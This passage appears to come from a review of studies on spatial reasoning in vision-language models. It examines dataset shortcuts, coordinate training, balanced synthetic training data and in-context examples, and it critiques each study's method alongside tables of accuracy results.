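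The above-below pairs also contain a new clue, because the original is a photograph and its partner is generated by GLIGEN. A model could learn to give the usual relation for photographs and the opposite for generated images. If 94% of the originals showed the usual arrangement, a model using this rule would score 94% on both halves without comparing positions. Zhang and colleagues' argument against overfitting is that "above" and "below" are equally common and neither caption always goes with a generated image. That rules out a link between generated images and one word, but a model could still combine traces of image generation with the object names. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't help, because both sets contain the same kind of traces.

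Nobody has shown that the models used this rule, but it would explain why CLIP did so much better on above and below than on left and right, where both pictures are photographs. LLaVA-1.5's 95.7% on left and right is harder to explain by names or traces, and is the best evidence in the study that pairing opposite pictures taught a model to use the layout. Regenerating the originals with GLIGEN would have shown whether the models used the rule on above and below.

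In *Learning to Localize Objects Improves Spatial Reasoning in Visual-LLMs*, Ranasinghe, Shukla and colleagues (2024) trained a model similar to LLaVA to read and write coordinates as ordinary text. When asked where an object was, the model had to give the corners of the box around it, on a scale from 0 to 224. It also learned to say when an object was absent and to describe whatever was at given coordinates. Their test, COCO-Spatial-27K, has 26,716 questions about photographs in which the objects are clearly on opposite sides or at different heights.

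| | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 86.1% | 4.7% | 50.4% | 48.6% |
| LLaVA | 84.5% | 36.5% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| With coordinate training | 79.7% | 59.2% | 64.2% | 65.9% |

BLIP-2 and LLaVA both strongly favored answering "left". Coordinate training reduced this bias, and the average of the left and right scores rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. (The paper's overall left-right score for LLaVA, 55.1%, doesn't fit its separate scores if the two answers are equally common, as they seem to be in the other rows.) Object names predict left and right poorly, so the gain probably doesn't come from the category shortcut.

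The gain of six or seven points on above and below is more doubtful. Ranasinghe and colleagues describe no control for category and position in the training or the test. A model can reduce its training error on "Where is the kite?" by learning that kites usually have small vertical coordinates. The test photographs also came from the part of COCO that supplied the training boxes, so the model had probably seen many of them during training, along with the coordinates of the objects.

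Scores rose to 76.5% for left-right and 74.1% for above-below when the prompt contained two solved examples about the same picture. In the left-right version, the examples gave the position of object A relative to object B, and the question asked about A and a third object, C. Because B and C were always on the same side of A, a model could work out the answer from the examples.

### Balanced training data since 2025

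Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, removed the correlation from the training data. They trained models on 1,296 pictures of a single coloured shape on a black background, drawn from a set that covered every position equally. For comparison, they also trained models on about 1,300 questions on COCO photographs balanced by category and position, and on 161,086 unbalanced COCO questions. They tested whether the models could identify which of nine regions of a COCO photograph contained an object.

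| Accuracy on COCO photographs | No extra training | Synthetic shapes | Balanced COCO | Full COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 43% | 67% | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45% | 65% | 64% | 26% |
| Molmo | 37% | 58% | 45% | 6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 39% | 60% | 61% | 20% |
| CLIP | 22% | 22% | 36% | 36% |

The synthetic pictures contained no shoes, lamps or kites, so they couldn't have taught the models where such things usually are. The gains of 13 to 21 points in the four models other than CLIP must come from something else, such as using the layout better or defaulting less to certain regions. Before training, several of the models often answered "top" or "bottom" for objects in the middle row.

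The models probably did poorly after training on the full COCO set because the training damaged their ability to answer in the required form, rather than because ordinary photographs taught them the shortcut. A model that had learned only the usual positions should still do well on COCO photographs, but LLaVA-NeXT scored 0%, far below the 11% expected from guessing. Rizzoli and colleagues report overall accuracy on COCO but no separate score for objects in unusual places, so it remains unknown whether balanced training made the models rely less on categories.

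Balanced pairs don't always help. *Discarded or Unreachable?* used contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, and included each picture's exact mirror image among the 1,023 wrong matches in its batch. Accuracy on What'sUp stayed at chance, although a linear probe could read left and right from the encoder's output. In a further test that rotated the arrangement of two objects but kept the objects upright, the six trained models scored between 22.1% and 26.6% (chance is 25%). The contrast with CounterCurate suggests that CLIP's gains on Flickr30k-Positions might not carry over to other pictures, though the two training procedures also differed.

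Spatial training in general has had mixed results on counter items for height, as Min and colleagues found with NVILA and Qwen2.5-VL. Zou and Marttinen also tested SpaceThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on synthetic examples of spatial reasoning, which scored only 32.4% on their rendered height conflicts.

For object names, the closest thing to a remedy with results on counter items requires no training. Wang and colleagues put 16 solved examples in the prompt, balancing the answers and mixing usual and edited pictures where possible. The table shows the change in accuracy on spatial relations, in percentage points.

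| Qwen3-VL | Usual arrangement | Edited arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| 8B | +7.8 | −3.4 |
| 32B | −0.2 | +5.2 |
| 235B | +2.9 | +12.3 |

The largest model meets the standard, because its accuracy rose on the edited pictures and did not fall on the usual ones. The 32-billion-parameter model improved less. The examples reduced its gap between the two groups from 42.0 points to about 36.6.

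Part of the improvement could come from the answer words, because balanced examples show the model that "top" and "bottom" can be correct. Wang and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because models of every size would then have improved, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model did worse on the edited pictures. But they also found that their smaller models barely responded to the content of the examples, which weakens that argument. Repeating the experiment with examples that contain all the answer words but only usual arrangements would separate the effect of the answer words from that of the unusual arrangements.
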